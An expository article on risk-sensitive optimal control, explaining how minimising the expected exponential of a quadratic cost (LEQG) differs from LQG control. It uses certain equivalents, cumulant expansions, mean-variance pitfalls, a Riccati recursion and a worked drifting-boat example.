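# Exponential utility of quadratic control cost: risk sensitivity in optimal control

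## What is a quadratic control cost, and what does it mean to take its utility?

Optimal control is the mathematics of steering a system, such as a vehicle or a furnace, at the least cost. When chance disturbs the system, the cost of a run is uncertain, and designers usually pick the controller with the lowest average cost. Risk-sensitive control is for designers who also care how widely the cost varies. In its best-known form, the designer minimises the expected value of an exponential function of a quadratic cost, which is the sum of squared errors and squared efforts. Smith and Chapman (2021), in *On Exponential Utility and Conditional Value-at-Risk as Risk-Averse Performance Criteria*, list missile guidance, inventory control, vehicle suspensions and satellite attitude among its uses.

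### A drifting boat and its cost

Take a small survey boat that has to stay on a straight line while the water pushes it about. Two numbers describe its situation at any moment: its distance from the line and its sideways speed. Together they form a vector x, the state. Let u be the sideways thrust. After one second the new distance is the old distance plus the speed, and the new speed is the old speed plus the thrust plus whatever push the water gave. Both rules are linear, so a single equation holds them:

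x' = Ax + Bu + w

Here x' is the next state, the matrix A describes how the boat coasts, B describes how thrust changes the state, and w is the unpredictable push. The standard assumption is that w is Gaussian (bell-shaped) with mean zero and independent from one second to the next. The covariance matrix W of w measures how strong the noise is.

The designer wants the boat near the line and also wants to save fuel, and these aims conflict. The quadratic cost C puts a price on both. For a run of n steps,

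C = ½ Σ (xₜᵀQxₜ + uₜᵀRuₜ) + ½ xₙᵀQₙxₙ

where the sum runs from t = 0 to n − 1. The matrix Q holds the prices of squared errors in the state, R holds the prices of squared effort, and Qₙ prices the state in which the run ends. Because of the squares, being two metres off the line costs four times as much as being one metre off. Q may contain zeros (the designer may not care about speed, say), but R must be strictly positive, since otherwise unlimited thrust would be free. The factor ½ is there only to tidy the algebra, and some authors leave it out.

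The designer chooses Q and R. If the designer minimises the average cost, only their relative size matters, because doubling both doubles every possible cost without changing the best controller. With exponential utility, the scale of C also matters, so doubling both can change the best controller.

### Steering for the lowest average cost

Since the pushes are random, C is random. Linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) control minimises the expected value E[C] over all feedback rules, which choose the thrust based on the current state. Stanford University's lecture slides *Linear Quadratic Regulator* derive the best thrust, which is a linear function of the state, u = Kx. The gain K is calculated backwards from the end of the run using A, B, Q and R, and does not depend on the noise covariance W.

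A one-step problem is small enough to show why. Reduce the boat to one number, its distance from the line, let thrust move it directly, so that x' = x + u + w, and set every weight to 1. The boat starts 2 metres off and gets one correction. Its cost is ½(2² + u² + (2 + u + w)²). In the expected value, the terms containing w to the first power vanish because w has mean zero, which leaves

E[C] = ½(4 + u² + (2 + u)² + W)

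W appears in a separate term that does not depend on u, so the best correction is u = −1 whatever the noise. The expected cost is then 3 + W/2, which is 3 in still water (W = 0), 3.5 when W is 1, and 5 when W is 4.

This is the certainty-equivalence principle, which Hansen and Sargent (2004), in *“Certainty Equivalence” and “Model Uncertainty”*, trace to Herbert Simon in 1956 and Henri Theil in 1957. They describe a two-step method in which the decision maker first solves the problem as if the whole future were known, then replaces the unknown future values with their best forecasts. The best forecast of a zero-mean push is zero, so the designer can solve the boat's problem as if the water were still. Hansen and Sargent point out that such a decision maker would prefer less noise but makes the same decisions however much there is.

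The optimal feedback rule in LQG control responds at each step to where the noise has put the system, but it doesn't depend on how large the noise tends to be. Lall, in *Linear Quadratic Stochastic Control*, compares four ways of steering a system with five state variables and two inputs over 30 steps. The optimal feedback rule had an average cost of 224.2. A fixed plan, computed at the start on the assumption of no noise and never revised, had an average cost of 423.7, hardly better than the 442.0 of not steering at all. Perfect foreknowledge of the noise would have reduced the cost to 137.6.

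Over many steps, noise adds ½ Σ Tr(Pₜ₊₁W) to the expected cost. Here Tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and P is the matrix in the cost-to-go, the lowest expected cost from a given state and time onward, which for this problem is ½xᵀPx plus a constant. Lall interprets each term in the sum as the average cost of correcting for one disturbance. The formula holds for zero-mean noise even if it isn't Gaussian, provided that the noise is added to the state, the system is linear and the cost is quadratic.

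### Ranking uncertain costs

Total cost is a random variable, as *Risk-Sensitive Stochastic Optimal Control on Positive Cones* (2026) points out, so comparing controllers requires a criterion for judging its distribution. Minimising E[C] considers only the mean. One example in that paper compares a guaranteed cost of 5 with an action that might cost 10. If the second action costs either 0 or 10 with equal probability, both actions cost 5 on average, and an LQG designer has no reason to choose between them. But a boat captain with only enough fuel for a cost of 8 has reason to prefer the guaranteed 5, because the other action would run the boat out of fuel half the time.

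Expected utility theory is the standard way to describe such preferences. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if a person's choices among gambles meet a few consistency conditions, there is a function u such that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher expected value of u. This function is called the person's von Neumann–Morgenstern utility. The choices determine u only up to scale and origin, because multiplying it by a positive number or adding a constant does not change the ranking of gambles. The curvature of u describes the person's attitude to risk.

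Smaller costs are better, so it is simpler to work with a disutility D and minimise its expected value. Stanford University's *Risk Averse Control* describes a risk-averse person as having a utility of gains that rises ever more slowly and a disutility of costs that rises ever faster. If D(c) = c², for example, the sure cost of 5 has a disutility of 25. The gamble, with equal chances of a cost of 0 or 10, has an expected disutility of ½ × 0 + ½ × 100 = 50, so this person takes the sure cost.

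The certain equivalent shows how much worse the gamble is in units of cost. It is the sure cost that the decision maker ranks equal to the gamble, found by solving D(certain equivalent) = E[D(C)]. For the squared disutility it is √50, or about 7.07, so this person would accept a sure cost of 7.07 to avoid a gamble whose average cost is 5. The difference of 2.07 is the risk premium, which HET Website's *The Theory of Risk Aversion* defines for income as the most a person would give up to avoid the risk.

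A certain equivalent has little to do with the certainty-equivalence principle, despite the similar names. The first is the sure cost that someone would find as acceptable as a given gamble, and the second is a theorem about controlling linear systems. Many economists add to the confusion by calling the first a "certainty equivalent".

One more idea from economics is necessary, a measure of how risk-averse a disutility is. The second derivative D'' will not do by itself, because multiplying D by ten multiplies D'' by ten without altering a single choice. Kenneth Arrow and John Pratt solved this in the 1960s, Pratt in *Risk aversion in the small and in the large*. Toda (2017), in *Risk Aversion*, starts from a person with wealth w who faces a small gamble ε with mean zero, and looks for the sure loss a that would be equally bad:

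E[u(w + ε)] = u(w − a)

For a small gamble the left side is roughly u(w) + ½u''(w)·Var(ε), and the right side is roughly u(w) − a·u'(w). Equating them gives

a ≈ ½ · (−u''(w)/u'(w)) · Var(ε)

The ratio −u''/u' is the Arrow–Pratt coefficient of absolute risk aversion, and rescaling u does not affect it. Multiplying it by half the variance of a small gamble gives the approximate risk premium. For a disutility of cost D, the coefficient is D''/D'. With D(c) = c² it equals 1/c, which is 0.2 at a cost of 5. The gamble between 0 and 10 has a variance of 25, so the formula predicts a premium of 2.5. The true premium is 2.07, so the approximation is fairly close even though the gamble is large.

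### The exponential criterion

A person with squared disutility grows less risk-averse, by this measure, as costs rise. The exponential disutility has the same coefficient everywhere:

D(c) = (exp(θc) − 1)/θ

The first derivative of D is exp(θc) and its second is θ·exp(θc), so D''/D' equals θ at every level of cost. The risk-sensitivity parameter θ is therefore the Arrow–Pratt coefficient. When θ is positive, D curves upward and the decision maker is averse to variable cost. When θ is negative, D still rises with cost but flattens out, and the decision maker is attracted to variable cost, since a chance of a very low cost outweighs an equal chance of a very high one. Ronald Howard and James Matheson offered a justification for why a decision maker should have a constant coefficient. The units of θ are the inverse of the units of C, so a designer who doubles Q and R must halve θ to keep the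 same preferences.

Setting D(certain equivalent) equal to E[D(C)] and solving gives the certain equivalent of a random cost:

(1/θ) log E[exp(θC)]

LEQG (linear-exponential-quadratic-Gaussian) control keeps the linear system, quadratic cost and Gaussian noise of the LQG problem, but looks for the feedback rule that minimises (1/θ) log E[exp(θC)], where C is the quadratic cost. Taking the logarithm and dividing by θ puts the score back into units of cost, so a sure cost of 5 scores 5. Dividing by θ also ensures that lower costs get lower scores when θ is negative. An even gamble between costs of 0 and 10 scores 6.20 at θ = 0.1, so a decision maker with that θ prefers a sure cost of 5. At θ = −0.1 the gamble scores 3.80, and the decision maker takes it.

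At θ = 0 the expression reads 0/0, but it has a perfectly good limit. L'Hôpital's rule replaces the top and the bottom of the fraction by their derivatives with respect to θ. The derivative of the bottom is 1. The derivative of the top is

E[C·exp(θC)] / E[exp(θC)]

which equals E[C] when θ is zero. So the criterion tends to the ordinary expected cost, and LQG control is the special case of a risk-neutral designer. The gamble shows the approach: its certain equivalent is 6.20 at θ = 0.1, about 5.12 at θ = 0.01, and 5 in the limit. Cherian, Isik and Halder (2026), in *Linear Exponential Quadratic Gaussian Covariance Steering*, use the same criterion, with the ½ in the cost and the same limit. The quantity also goes by the name of entropic risk measure, and *Approximation of risk-averse optimal feedback control* (2025) notes that it rises strictly with θ for any cost that is not constant.

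Taking the exponential complicates the problem. The expected exponential of a squared Gaussian variable is finite only when θ is small enough, so the assumption of Gaussian noise, which LQG control could do without, matters a great deal here. In the one-step boat problem, W no longer appears in a separate term, so the best correction depends on how rough the water is.

### Origins and signs

Howard and Matheson (1972) introduced the idea in *Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes*, where they maximised the certain equivalent of reward for systems that jump at random between a finite number of states. Jacobson (1973) extended it to linear systems with quadratic costs in *Optimal stochastic linear systems with exponential performance criteria*, and found that the best controller is still linear but depends on the noise covariance. Speyer, Deyst and Jacobson (1974) took up the case where the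 controller cannot observe the state directly in *Optimization of stochastic linear systems with additive measurement and process noise*, and Whittle (1981) gave the theory for this case in *Risk-sensitive linear/quadratic/gaussian control*.

These authors and their successors used different sign conventions. In the criterion above, positive θ means risk-averse, and *Equivalence Between Continuous-Time Risk-Sensitive Control and Rényi Divergence Minimization* (2026) uses the same convention. Whittle also called his parameter θ, but with the opposite sign, so negative values mean risk-averse. Hansen and Sargent use a parameter σ and apply the exponential to utility, which is minus the cost, so negative values again mean risk-averse. They also omit the ½, so their utility equals −2C when there is no discounting. The table gives the conversions, with Whittle's parameter written as θ_W and his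 criterion in the form Smith and Chapman use.

| Convention | Criterion as written | Risk-averse when | Equivalent θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cherian and colleagues | (1/θ) log E[exp(θC)] | θ > 0 | θ |
| Whittle, if the cost Z includes the ½ (Z = C) | −(2/θ_W) log E[exp(−θ_W Z/2)] | θ_W < 0 | −θ_W/2 |
| Whittle, if the cost Z omits the ½ (Z = 2C) | −(2/θ_W) log E[exp(−θ_W Z/2)] | θ_W < 0 | −θ_W |
| Hansen and Sargent, with utility U = −2C | (2/σ) log E[exp(σU/2)] | σ < 0 | −σ |

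Economists use some of these symbols differently. Hansen and Sargent's θ equals −1/σ, the reciprocal of the θ in the last column, so a large value in their papers means the decision maker is close to risk-neutral. Some of this literature, including QuantEcon's *Robust Permanent Income and Pricing*, also swaps Q and R, so that Q weights the control and R weights the state.

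## How does the exponential change the ranking of uncertain costs?

The certain equivalent (1/θ) log E[exp(θC)] depends on the whole distribution of the cost and not only on its mean. Expanding it in powers of θ separates the contributions. Start from the series for the exponential:

E[exp(θC)] = 1 + θE[C] + ½θ²E[C²] + …

Now take the logarithm, using log(1 + z) = z − ½z² + …, and collect powers of θ. The result begins θE[C] + ½θ²(E[C²] − E[C]²), and the bracket is the variance. Dividing by θ gives

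certain equivalent = E[C] + (θ/2)·Var(C) + (θ²/6)·κ₃ + (θ³/24)·κ₄ + …

The mean, the variance, κ₃, κ₄ and so on are the cumulants of the cost. The third, κ₃, is the average cubed deviation from the mean, which is positive when the distribution has a long tail of high costs. Dividing κ₃ by the cube of the standard deviation gives the skewness. The fourth, κ₄, is the average fourth power of the deviation minus three times the squared variance. It is zero for a Gaussian and positive when the tails are heavier. *Risk Sensitive, Nonlinear Optimal Control* (Farshidian and Buchli, 2015) uses this expansion to explain why a controller responds to noise under an exponential criterion but not under the ordinary quadratic one.

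The variance term changes sign with θ, but the κ₃ term does not, because its coefficient contains θ². So if two gambles have the same mean and variance, both risk-averse and risk-seeking designers have reason to avoid the one with the long tail of high costs.

For the even gamble between costs of 0 and 10, the mean is 5 and the variance is 25, so at θ = 0.1 the first two terms give 6.25. The gamble is symmetric, so κ₃ is zero, and the κ₄ term subtracts 0.05, giving 6.20, which matches the exact value to two decimals. Papers that follow Whittle's convention, such as *Risk-Sensitivity in Sensorimotor Control* (Braun, Nagengast and Wolpert, 2011), write the second term as −θ/4 times the variance, which is the same quantity after conversion.

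### A squared Gaussian

Quadratic costs are less well behaved than that gamble. Suppose the boat's final distance from the line is x, a Gaussian variable with mean 0 and variance 1, and the only cost is C = ½x². The density of x is proportional to exp(−x²/2). Multiplying it by exp(θx²/2) gives a curve proportional to exp(−(1 − θ)x²/2), which is a wider bell. Its area, relative to the original, is 1/√(1 − θ), and this is the expected exponential cost. The certain equivalent is therefore

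−(1/2θ) ln(1 − θ)

Ewald (2026), whose paper shares the title *Risk Aversion in the Small and in the Large* with Pratt's, derives a more general formula of this kind for payoffs with both linear and squared Gaussian terms. The table compares the exact value with the approximations from the first two and first three cumulants.

| θ | Exact certain equivalent | Mean and variance only | With the third cumulant |
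|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.405 | 0.375 | 0.417 |
| near 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.625 | 0.667 |
| 0.9 | 1.279 | 0.725 | 0.860 |
| 1 | infinite | 0.75 | 0.917 |

At θ = 1 the two exponents cancel, the bell curve becomes a flat line, and the area under it is infinite. Someone with that θ would prefer any sure cost, however large, to this gamble. The mean-variance column doesn't show this. Whole control problems break down in the same way when θ is too large.

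The gap comes from the long right tail of a squared Gaussian. With each extra unit of cost, high values of C become rarer by a factor of roughly e, or 2.7, while exp(θC) grows by a factor of e to the power θ. As θ approaches 1, this growth almost offsets the rarity, so very unlikely costs contribute a great deal to the average of exp(θC). A Gaussian cost has a much thinner tail. If C were Gaussian with the same mean and variance, both 0.5, it would exceed 3 about 0.02% of the time, compared with 1.4% for the squared Gaussian.

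If the cost is Gaussian, every cumulant after the second is zero and the mean-variance score is exact. Johnstone and Lindley (2013), in *Mean-Variance and Expected Utility*, give this as one of the standard ways to reconcile mean-variance analysis with expected utility. The cost here is the square of a Gaussian variable, so this justification doesn't apply. It doesn't apply to LQG problems in general either. According to *Mean and variance of the LQG cost function* (2016), their total cost follows a generalised noncentral chi-squared distribution, the distribution of a weighted sum of squared Gaussians.

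Adding more cumulants improves the approximation slowly. The cumulants of ½x² are ½, ½, 1, 3, 12 and so on, growing like factorials, and the first ten still give a score of only 1.177 at θ = 0.9. Adding up many independent costs over a long run doesn't reduce the proportional error either. The total of a hundred independent copies of ½x² is much closer to Gaussian than one copy, but cumulants of independent costs add, so the exact score and the mean-variance score both grow a hundredfold.

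*Beyond Expectation* (2026) gives another way to see how the tail enters. It proves that the certain equivalent of a bounded random variable C is the average, over all s from 0 to θ, of the mean of C after its probabilities are reweighted in proportion to exp(sC). The identity also holds for the squared Gaussian, which is unbounded, as long as θ is below 1. The reweighted mean is then 1/(2(1 − s)), which rises from 0.5 at s = 0 to 5 at s = 0.9, and its average over that range is 1.279.

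On the risk-seeking side, the certain equivalent is always finite, but the mean-variance score can be negative even though the cost cannot. At θ = −3, the score is −0.25, while the exact certain equivalent is 0.231.

### When the variance is enough

The survey *Risk-averse autonomous systems* (2021) states that the usual reading of exponential utility as mean plus variance holds only when θ times the variance is small. Lin and Shi (2026), in *A Partially Observed Stochastic Linear Stackelberg Differential Game with Poisson Jumps*, adopt the mean-variance form for convenience in a game between a leader and a follower, and call the version with the full exponential "rather different and difficult".

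A small variance is not quite sufficient, though. Ewald constructs gambles whose variance shrinks to nothing while the approximate risk premium stays wrong by a fixed proportion. In terms of cost, let the cost rise by an amount a with a small probability p, and otherwise fall by just enough to keep the mean change at zero. As p shrinks, so do the variance and the true premium. But with exponential disutility the ratio of the true premium to the approximation, (θ/2)·Var(C), tends to

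2(exp(θa) − 1 − θa)/(θa)²

This is 1.44 when θa = 1 and 11.4 when θa = 5. The approximation is poor when the possible jump in cost is large compared with 1/θ, however rare the jump is. Ewald also proves that the approximation is correct to leading order for a broad class of smooth functions of Gaussian noise as the noise becomes small. A designer can therefore trust the variance when every disturbance is mild, but it is less reliable when the risk is a rare collision.

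### Choosing the worse option

The mean-variance score is an inaccurate substitute for the exponential one, and it can also favour a dominated option. Suppose a designer must choose between a sure cost of 10 and a gamble that costs 10 with probability 0.9 and nothing with probability 0.1. The gamble is never worse and is sometimes better, so it dominates the sure cost. The gamble has a mean of 9 and a variance of 9, so at θ = 1 its mean-variance score is 9 + 4.5 = 13.5, against 10 for the sure cost. A designer who minimises that score therefore chooses the sure cost, and would do so at every θ above 2/9.

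Variance counts an unexpectedly low cost as a risk. The exponential disutility always rises with cost, so replacing some outcomes with lower-cost ones can only reduce its expected value. The gamble, which costs 10 with probability 0.9 and 0 with probability 0.1, has a certain equivalent of ln(0.9·e¹⁰ + 0.1), or about 9.9, which is below the certain cost of 10. Any disutility that rises with cost has this property, not just the exponential.

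In *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, Majumdar and Pavone (2017) give an example with two robot controllers and four equally likely disturbances. The first controller costs 1, 2, 3 or 4, depending on the disturbance, and the second costs 2, 2, 3 or 4. Adding the variance to the mean gives 3.75 for the first and 3.4375 for the second, so a robot using this score would pick the second controller, even though its cost is never lower than the first's. Their weight on the variance corresponds to θ = 2, where the exponential scores are 3.379 and 3.386, which correctly favor the first controller by a small margin.

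Including more cumulants does not always improve the approximation. For the gamble between 10 and 0 at θ = 1, the totals after one, two, three and four terms are 9, 13.5, 1.5 and 18.75. The series does not converge at this θ, even though the certain equivalent is finite. The expansion shows which features of a gamble matter when θ is small, but it is a poor way to compute scores when θ is larger.

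Economists have argued about this defect since 1969, when the insurance theorist Karl Borch concluded that no rational investor could rank assets by mean and variance. Johnstone and Lindley illustrate the argument with two lottery tickets, each with two equally likely payoffs. Ticket A pays 25 or −5, and ticket B pays 45 or −5. Their means are 10 and 20, and their variances are 225 and 625. An investor who considers any two assets with those means and variances equally good must be indifferent between the tickets, even though B is plainly better because it has the same possible loss and a larger possible gain.

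David Baron replied in 1977 that ranking by mean and variance amounts to a quadratic utility, which rises to a peak and then falls. Borch's examples work because they include a payoff beyond the peak, where more money is worse. Johnstone and Lindley side with Baron and argue that an investor can use mean and variance coherently if no available asset can pay more than the peak amount. They add that excluding high payoffs is awkward because those often interest investors most.

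Another repair needs no such exclusion. Černý, Ruf and Schweizer (2025), in *Dynamically optimal portfolios for monotone mean–variance preferences*, study an investor who may give away part of the proceeds in good outcomes before the variance is calculated. Similarly, a designer can add hypothetical cost to the low-cost outcomes and use the lowest score that results. In the gamble between 10 and 0, the best addition raises the 0 to about 8.9 and lowers the score from 13.5 to 9.94. This is below 10, so the designer now chooses correctly.

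But the repaired score doesn't reflect further improvements. If the lucky outcome cost 5 instead of 0, the best padding would still raise it to 8.9 and the score would still be 9.94. *Strictly monotone mean-variance preferences with applications to portfolio selection* (2024) proves that, in general, the repaired preference never ranks a dominated option above the one that dominates it, but can rank the two equally. The exponential gives them slightly different scores, 9.8946 when the lucky outcome costs 0 and 9.8954 when it costs 5.

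### Cumulant control

Engineers were already penalising the variance of a control cost before Jacobson introduced the exponential criterion. Michael Sain proposed minimal cost variance control in the mid-1960s. In one version, described in *Mean and variance of the LQG cost function*, the designer fixes the mean cost and minimises the variance. *Variance Reduction of Quadcopter Trajectory Tracking in Turbulent Wind* (2021) instead minimises a weighted sum of the mean and variance to keep a small drone closer to its path in gusts. *Hardy-Schatten Norms of Systems, Output Energy Cumulants and Linear Quadro-Quartic Gaussian Control* (2012) makes a similar compromise for systems that run indefinitely, using the mean and variance of the output energy per unit time. Won's *Cost-Cumulants and Risk-Sensitive Control* applies minimal cost variance control to protecting buildings from earthquakes.

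Cumulant control generalises the idea. The designer chooses weights μ₁, μ₂, μ₃ and so on, and minimises

μ₁κ₁ + μ₂κ₂ + μ₃κ₃ + …

where κ₁ is the mean cost and κ₂ its variance. With a weight on the mean alone, this is LQG control. Weights on the mean and variance give minimal cost variance control. If μᵢ = θⁱ⁻¹/i! for every i, the sum is the expansion of the certain equivalent, and the problem is LEQG control. Mou, Liberty and colleagues, in *Linear Cumulant Control and Its Relationship to Risk-Sensitive Control*, prove the connection for systems with linear feedback.

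The general method lets the designer choose each weight separately, whereas the exponential fixes them all through the single number θ. A designer worried about earthquakes could penalise κ₃ heavily without changing the weight on variance. But an arbitrary choice of weights may not correspond to any disutility that rises with cost, so the designer loses the guarantee against dominated choices. Minimal cost variance control, which uses a mean-variance score, lacks this guarantee.

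The exponential is also easier to solve. Farshidian and Buchli object that adding a variance term to an LQ problem produces something that is no longer an LQ problem and has no efficient solution. Mou and colleagues avoid the difficulty by searching only among linear feedback rules. For any such rule, every cumulant of the cost is a quadratic function of the starting state plus a constant. A single-step case shows the pattern. If the boat's expected distance from the line is m, and a Gaussian push x with variance 1 moves it, then C = ½(m + x)² and the first three cumulants are

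½m² + ½, m² + ½, 3m² + 1

In a control problem that runs over time, the matrix for each cumulant depends on the matrices for all lower cumulants. Mou and colleagues show that, with the exponential's weights, this infinite chain of equations adds up to one matrix equation of the same size as the original problem.

### Spread in the state and spread in the cost

All of this concerns variation in the cost, which is easy to confuse with variation in the state. An LQG designer is not indifferent to the second. For any random position x,

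E[x²] = (E[x])² + Var(x)

so the expected quadratic cost already contains a charge for the variance of the position. Given a choice between being exactly 1 metre off the line and being 0 or 2 metres off with equal chances, the LQG designer takes the first. With C = ½x² it costs 0.5, and the second costs 1 on average.

If the certain position is √2 metres (about 1.41) instead of 1 metre, its cost is exactly 1. The gamble's cost is 0 or 2, which also averages 1, so the LQG designer is indifferent between the two. At θ = 0.5 the gamble's certain equivalent is 1.24, so a risk-averse designer chooses the certain 1.41 metres. At θ = −0.5 it is 0.76, so a risk-seeking designer gambles. Braun and colleagues likewise describe minimising an expected cost in models of human movement as risk-neutral with respect to the cost, however the cost depends on the movement.

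When θ is not zero, the curvature of the square combines with that of the exponential. The disutility of position x is (exp(θx²/2) − 1)/θ, and its second derivative is (1 + θx²)·exp(θx²/2). For positive θ, the second derivative is positive everywhere and grows with distance from the line, so the designer dislikes spread in position more the further out the boat is. For negative θ, the second derivative changes sign at a distance of 1/√|θ|. A designer with θ = −0.5 dislikes small random movements within 1.41 metres of the line, where the curvature of the square outweighs that of the exponential, and welcomes them further out.

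A designer worried about bad runs needs to limit the variability of the cost, but several control methods limit the variability of something else. Minimum variance control, for example, reduces the variance of the system's output but does not directly limit the variance of the cost. *Linear Quadratic Control with Risk Constraints* (Tsiamis, 2021) points out that LQ controllers can do badly in rare extreme events even though they are the best on average. It limits how unpredictable the quadratic state penalty itself is from one step to the next, and the resulting controller regulates the state more strictly in directions where large penalties and large prediction errors coincide.

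The boat that expects to be m metres off the line shows why the difference matters for choosing an action. As in the earlier one-step problem, a push with variance 1 only adds a constant to the expected cost, so for the LQG designer an expected offset of 2 metres adds 2 to the score whatever the noise. The variance of the cost, however, is m² + ½, which is 0.5 on the line and 4.5 at 2 metres. The quadratic cost is steeper there, so the same push changes it more. The certain equivalent for this case is

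m²/(2(1 − θ)) − (1/2θ) ln(1 − θ)

and at θ = 0.5 the 2-metre offset adds 4 to it instead of 2.

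## How is the optimal controller found, and how does noise enter it?

Since a risk-averse designer puts a higher price on an expected offset, that designer should correct more of it. The one-step boat problem, with its starting offset of 2 metres, shows how much more. For a correction u and a push with variance W, the certain equivalent is

½(4 + u²) + (2 + u)²/(2(1 − θW)) − (1/2θ) ln(1 − θW)

The last term does not depend on u, so setting the derivative of the rest to zero gives u = −2/(2 − θW). At θ = 0 this is the LQG correction of −1. A designer with θ = 0.25 corrects by 1 metre in still water, 1.14 metres when W is 1 and 1.33 metres when W is 2. One with θ = −0.25 corrects less as the water gets rougher, by 1, 0.89 and 0.8 metres in the same three conditions.

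### Working backwards from the end

For a run of many steps the standard method is dynamic programming, which solves the last decision first and works back to the start. In LQG control it works because costs add up. It works for LEQG control because the exponential of a sum is a product. At any time t, the total cost is the cost so far plus the cost still to come, so

exp(θC) = exp(θ · cost so far) × exp(θ · cost to come)

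At time t, the designer already knows the first factor, and it is positive, so the feedback rule that is best for the second factor is also best for the product. For example, a boat that has accumulated a cost of 50 should steer exactly like one that has accumulated a cost of 5 if both are in the same place at the same speed.

Most other disutilities lack this property. With squared disutility, for example, the designer's risk aversion depends on the total cost, so the best thrust depends on the cost accumulated so far. The designer would have to add that running total to the original state x as an extra variable, which is unnecessary with the exponential.

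Let Vₜ(x) be the cost-to-go, which is now the lowest certain equivalent of all costs from time t onward, starting from state x. At the end of the run it is ½xᵀQₙx. Stanford University's *Linear Exponential Quadratic Regulator* gives the rule for each earlier time:

Vₜ(x) = minimum over u of { ½xᵀQx + ½uᵀRu + (1/θ) log E[exp(θVₜ₊₁(Ax + Bu + w))] }

The first two terms are the cost of the current step. The third is the certain equivalent of the cost of all later steps. LQG control would use the expected value of that cost instead.

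### The Gaussian integral

We argue by induction. Suppose the cost-to-go from the next state z is ½zᵀΠz plus a constant, which is true at the end of the run with Π = Qₙ. Given the current state x and control u, the noise makes z Gaussian with mean m = Ax + Bu and covariance W. We need the expected value of exp(½θzᵀΠz).

Multiplying this by the Gaussian density gives an exponential whose exponent is

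½θzᵀΠz − ½(z − m)ᵀW⁻¹(z − m)

The squared terms in z combine into −½zᵀ(W⁻¹ − θΠ)z. As with the single squared Gaussian, the area under the curve can be infinite. It is finite only if the matrix W⁻¹ − θΠ is positive definite, meaning that this expression is negative for every non-zero z. Completing the square then gives the area. Taking its logarithm and dividing by θ gives the certain equivalent

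½mᵀΠ̃m − (1/2θ) log det(I − θΠW)

where det is the determinant, I is the identity matrix, and

Π̃ = (Π⁻¹ − θW)⁻¹

When the state is a single number, Π̃ is Π/(1 − θWΠ). With Π = 1 this is the factor 1/(1 − θW) from the one-step problem.

Noise therefore adds a constant, which tends to the LQG term ½Tr(ΠW) as θ goes to zero. It also replaces Π with Π̃ as the matrix that weights an expected offset, which does not happen in LQG control. Π̃ is larger than Π for positive θ and smaller for negative θ.

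### The controller

Only two terms still depend on u:

½uᵀRu + ½(Ax + Bu)ᵀΠ̃(Ax + Bu)

This is the expression that an LQG designer minimises at each step, with Π̃ in place of Π. Setting its derivative to zero gives Ru + BᵀΠ̃(Ax + Bu) = 0, and solving for u gives

u = −Kx, with K = (R + BᵀΠ̃B)⁻¹BᵀΠ̃A

The minus sign is a convention, which makes K positive in simple cases. Putting this u back into the cost-to-go leaves a quadratic function of x plus a constant, which completes the induction. The whole calculation starts from Πₙ = Qₙ and rₙ = 0 and repeats five steps for t = n − 1, n − 2 and so on down to 0:

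1. Check that Πₜ₊₁⁻¹ − θW is positive definite. If it isn't, stop, because every thrust at time t has an infinite certain equivalent.
2. Compute Π̃ₜ₊₁ = (Πₜ₊₁⁻¹ − θW)⁻¹.
3. Compute the gain Kₜ = (R + BᵀΠ̃ₜ₊₁B)⁻¹BᵀΠ̃ₜ₊₁A.
4. Compute Πₜ = Q + AᵀΠ̃ₜ₊₁(A − BKₜ).
5. Compute the constant rₜ = rₜ₊₁ − (1/2θ) log det(I − θΠₜ₊₁W).

The cost-to-go is then Vₜ(x) = ½xᵀΠₜx + rₜ. This backward calculation is a Riccati recursion. As in LQG control, the designer can complete it before the run starts, but finding the gains now requires W. For negative θ, the check in the first step never fails, because −θW can only add to Π⁻¹.

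Shaiju and Petersen, in *A Formula for the Optimal Cost in the General Discrete-Time LEQG Problem*, derive a more compact form. For the problem here it reads

Πₜ = Q + Aᵀ(Πₜ₊₁⁻¹ − θW + BR⁻¹Bᵀ)⁻¹A

The matrix BR⁻¹Bᵀ measures how far the controls can move the state in each direction for a given control penalty. The noise term appears beside it, with the opposite sign when θ is positive. For a risk-averse designer, noise therefore affects the cost-to-go in the same way as weaker or more heavily penalized controls.

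### The survey boat again

The original survey boat has two state variables, distance and speed, and the water's push directly affects only speed. W therefore has a single non-zero entry, s, the variance of the push, and no inverse. If the designer penalizes distance but not speed, Πₙ has no inverse either. The method still works if the designer computes Π̃ as Π(I − θWΠ)⁻¹, which equals (Π⁻¹ − θW)⁻¹ when Π has an inverse.

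Let every squared distance and squared thrust have a weight of 1. A push in the last second changes only the final speed, which is not penalized. WΠₙ is therefore zero at the last step, so Π̃ equals Π and noise makes no difference. The last thrust also changes only the final speed, so its gain is zero.

One step earlier, the recursion gives

u = −(distance + 2 × speed)/(2 − θs)

With no thrust or push, the boat would finish at its present distance plus twice its present speed. The best thrust depends on this predicted offset exactly as the best correction depended on the 2-metre offset in the one-step problem. In this case, risk aversion increases the responses to distance and speed by the same proportion.

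### A boat that never stops

The effect of noise is easiest to see in a long run with one state variable. Setting A, B, Q and R to 1, as in the one-step boat problem, reduces the recursion to Πₜ = 1 + Kₜ. With a final Π of 1 and θW = 0.4, the gain is 0.625 with one step remaining, then 0.823, 0.871, 0.881 and 0.884 with two, three, four and five steps remaining. It barely changes further from the end.

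For a run without end, the designer minimises the average certain equivalent per step and uses a constant gain. Cui, Başar and Jiang (2022), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control*, state the conditions for a unique optimal controller. The controls must be able to stabilise the system, Q must be positive definite (or satisfy a weaker condition), and θ must be small enough. In the boat's case, setting Πₜ = Πₜ₊₁ = Π in the compact form gives Π² − Π = 1/(1 − θW), and so

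Π = [1 + √(1 + 4/(1 − θW))]/2 and K = Π − 1

This holds for θW below 0.5. The gain is the fraction of the current offset that the thrust cancels at each step. The table shows the gain for four designers, along with the boat's long-run behaviour. The last three columns are in units of W.

| θW | Gain K | Variance of position | Variance of thrust | Average cost per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.366 | 1.67 | 0.22 | 0.948 |
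| 0 | 0.618 | 1.17 | 0.45 | 0.809 |
| 0.2 | 0.725 | 1.08 | 0.57 | 0.825 |
| 0.4 | 0.884 | 1.01 | 0.79 | 0.903 |

The LQG designer, with θW = 0, cancels 62% of the offset each second. No other gain has a lower average cost.

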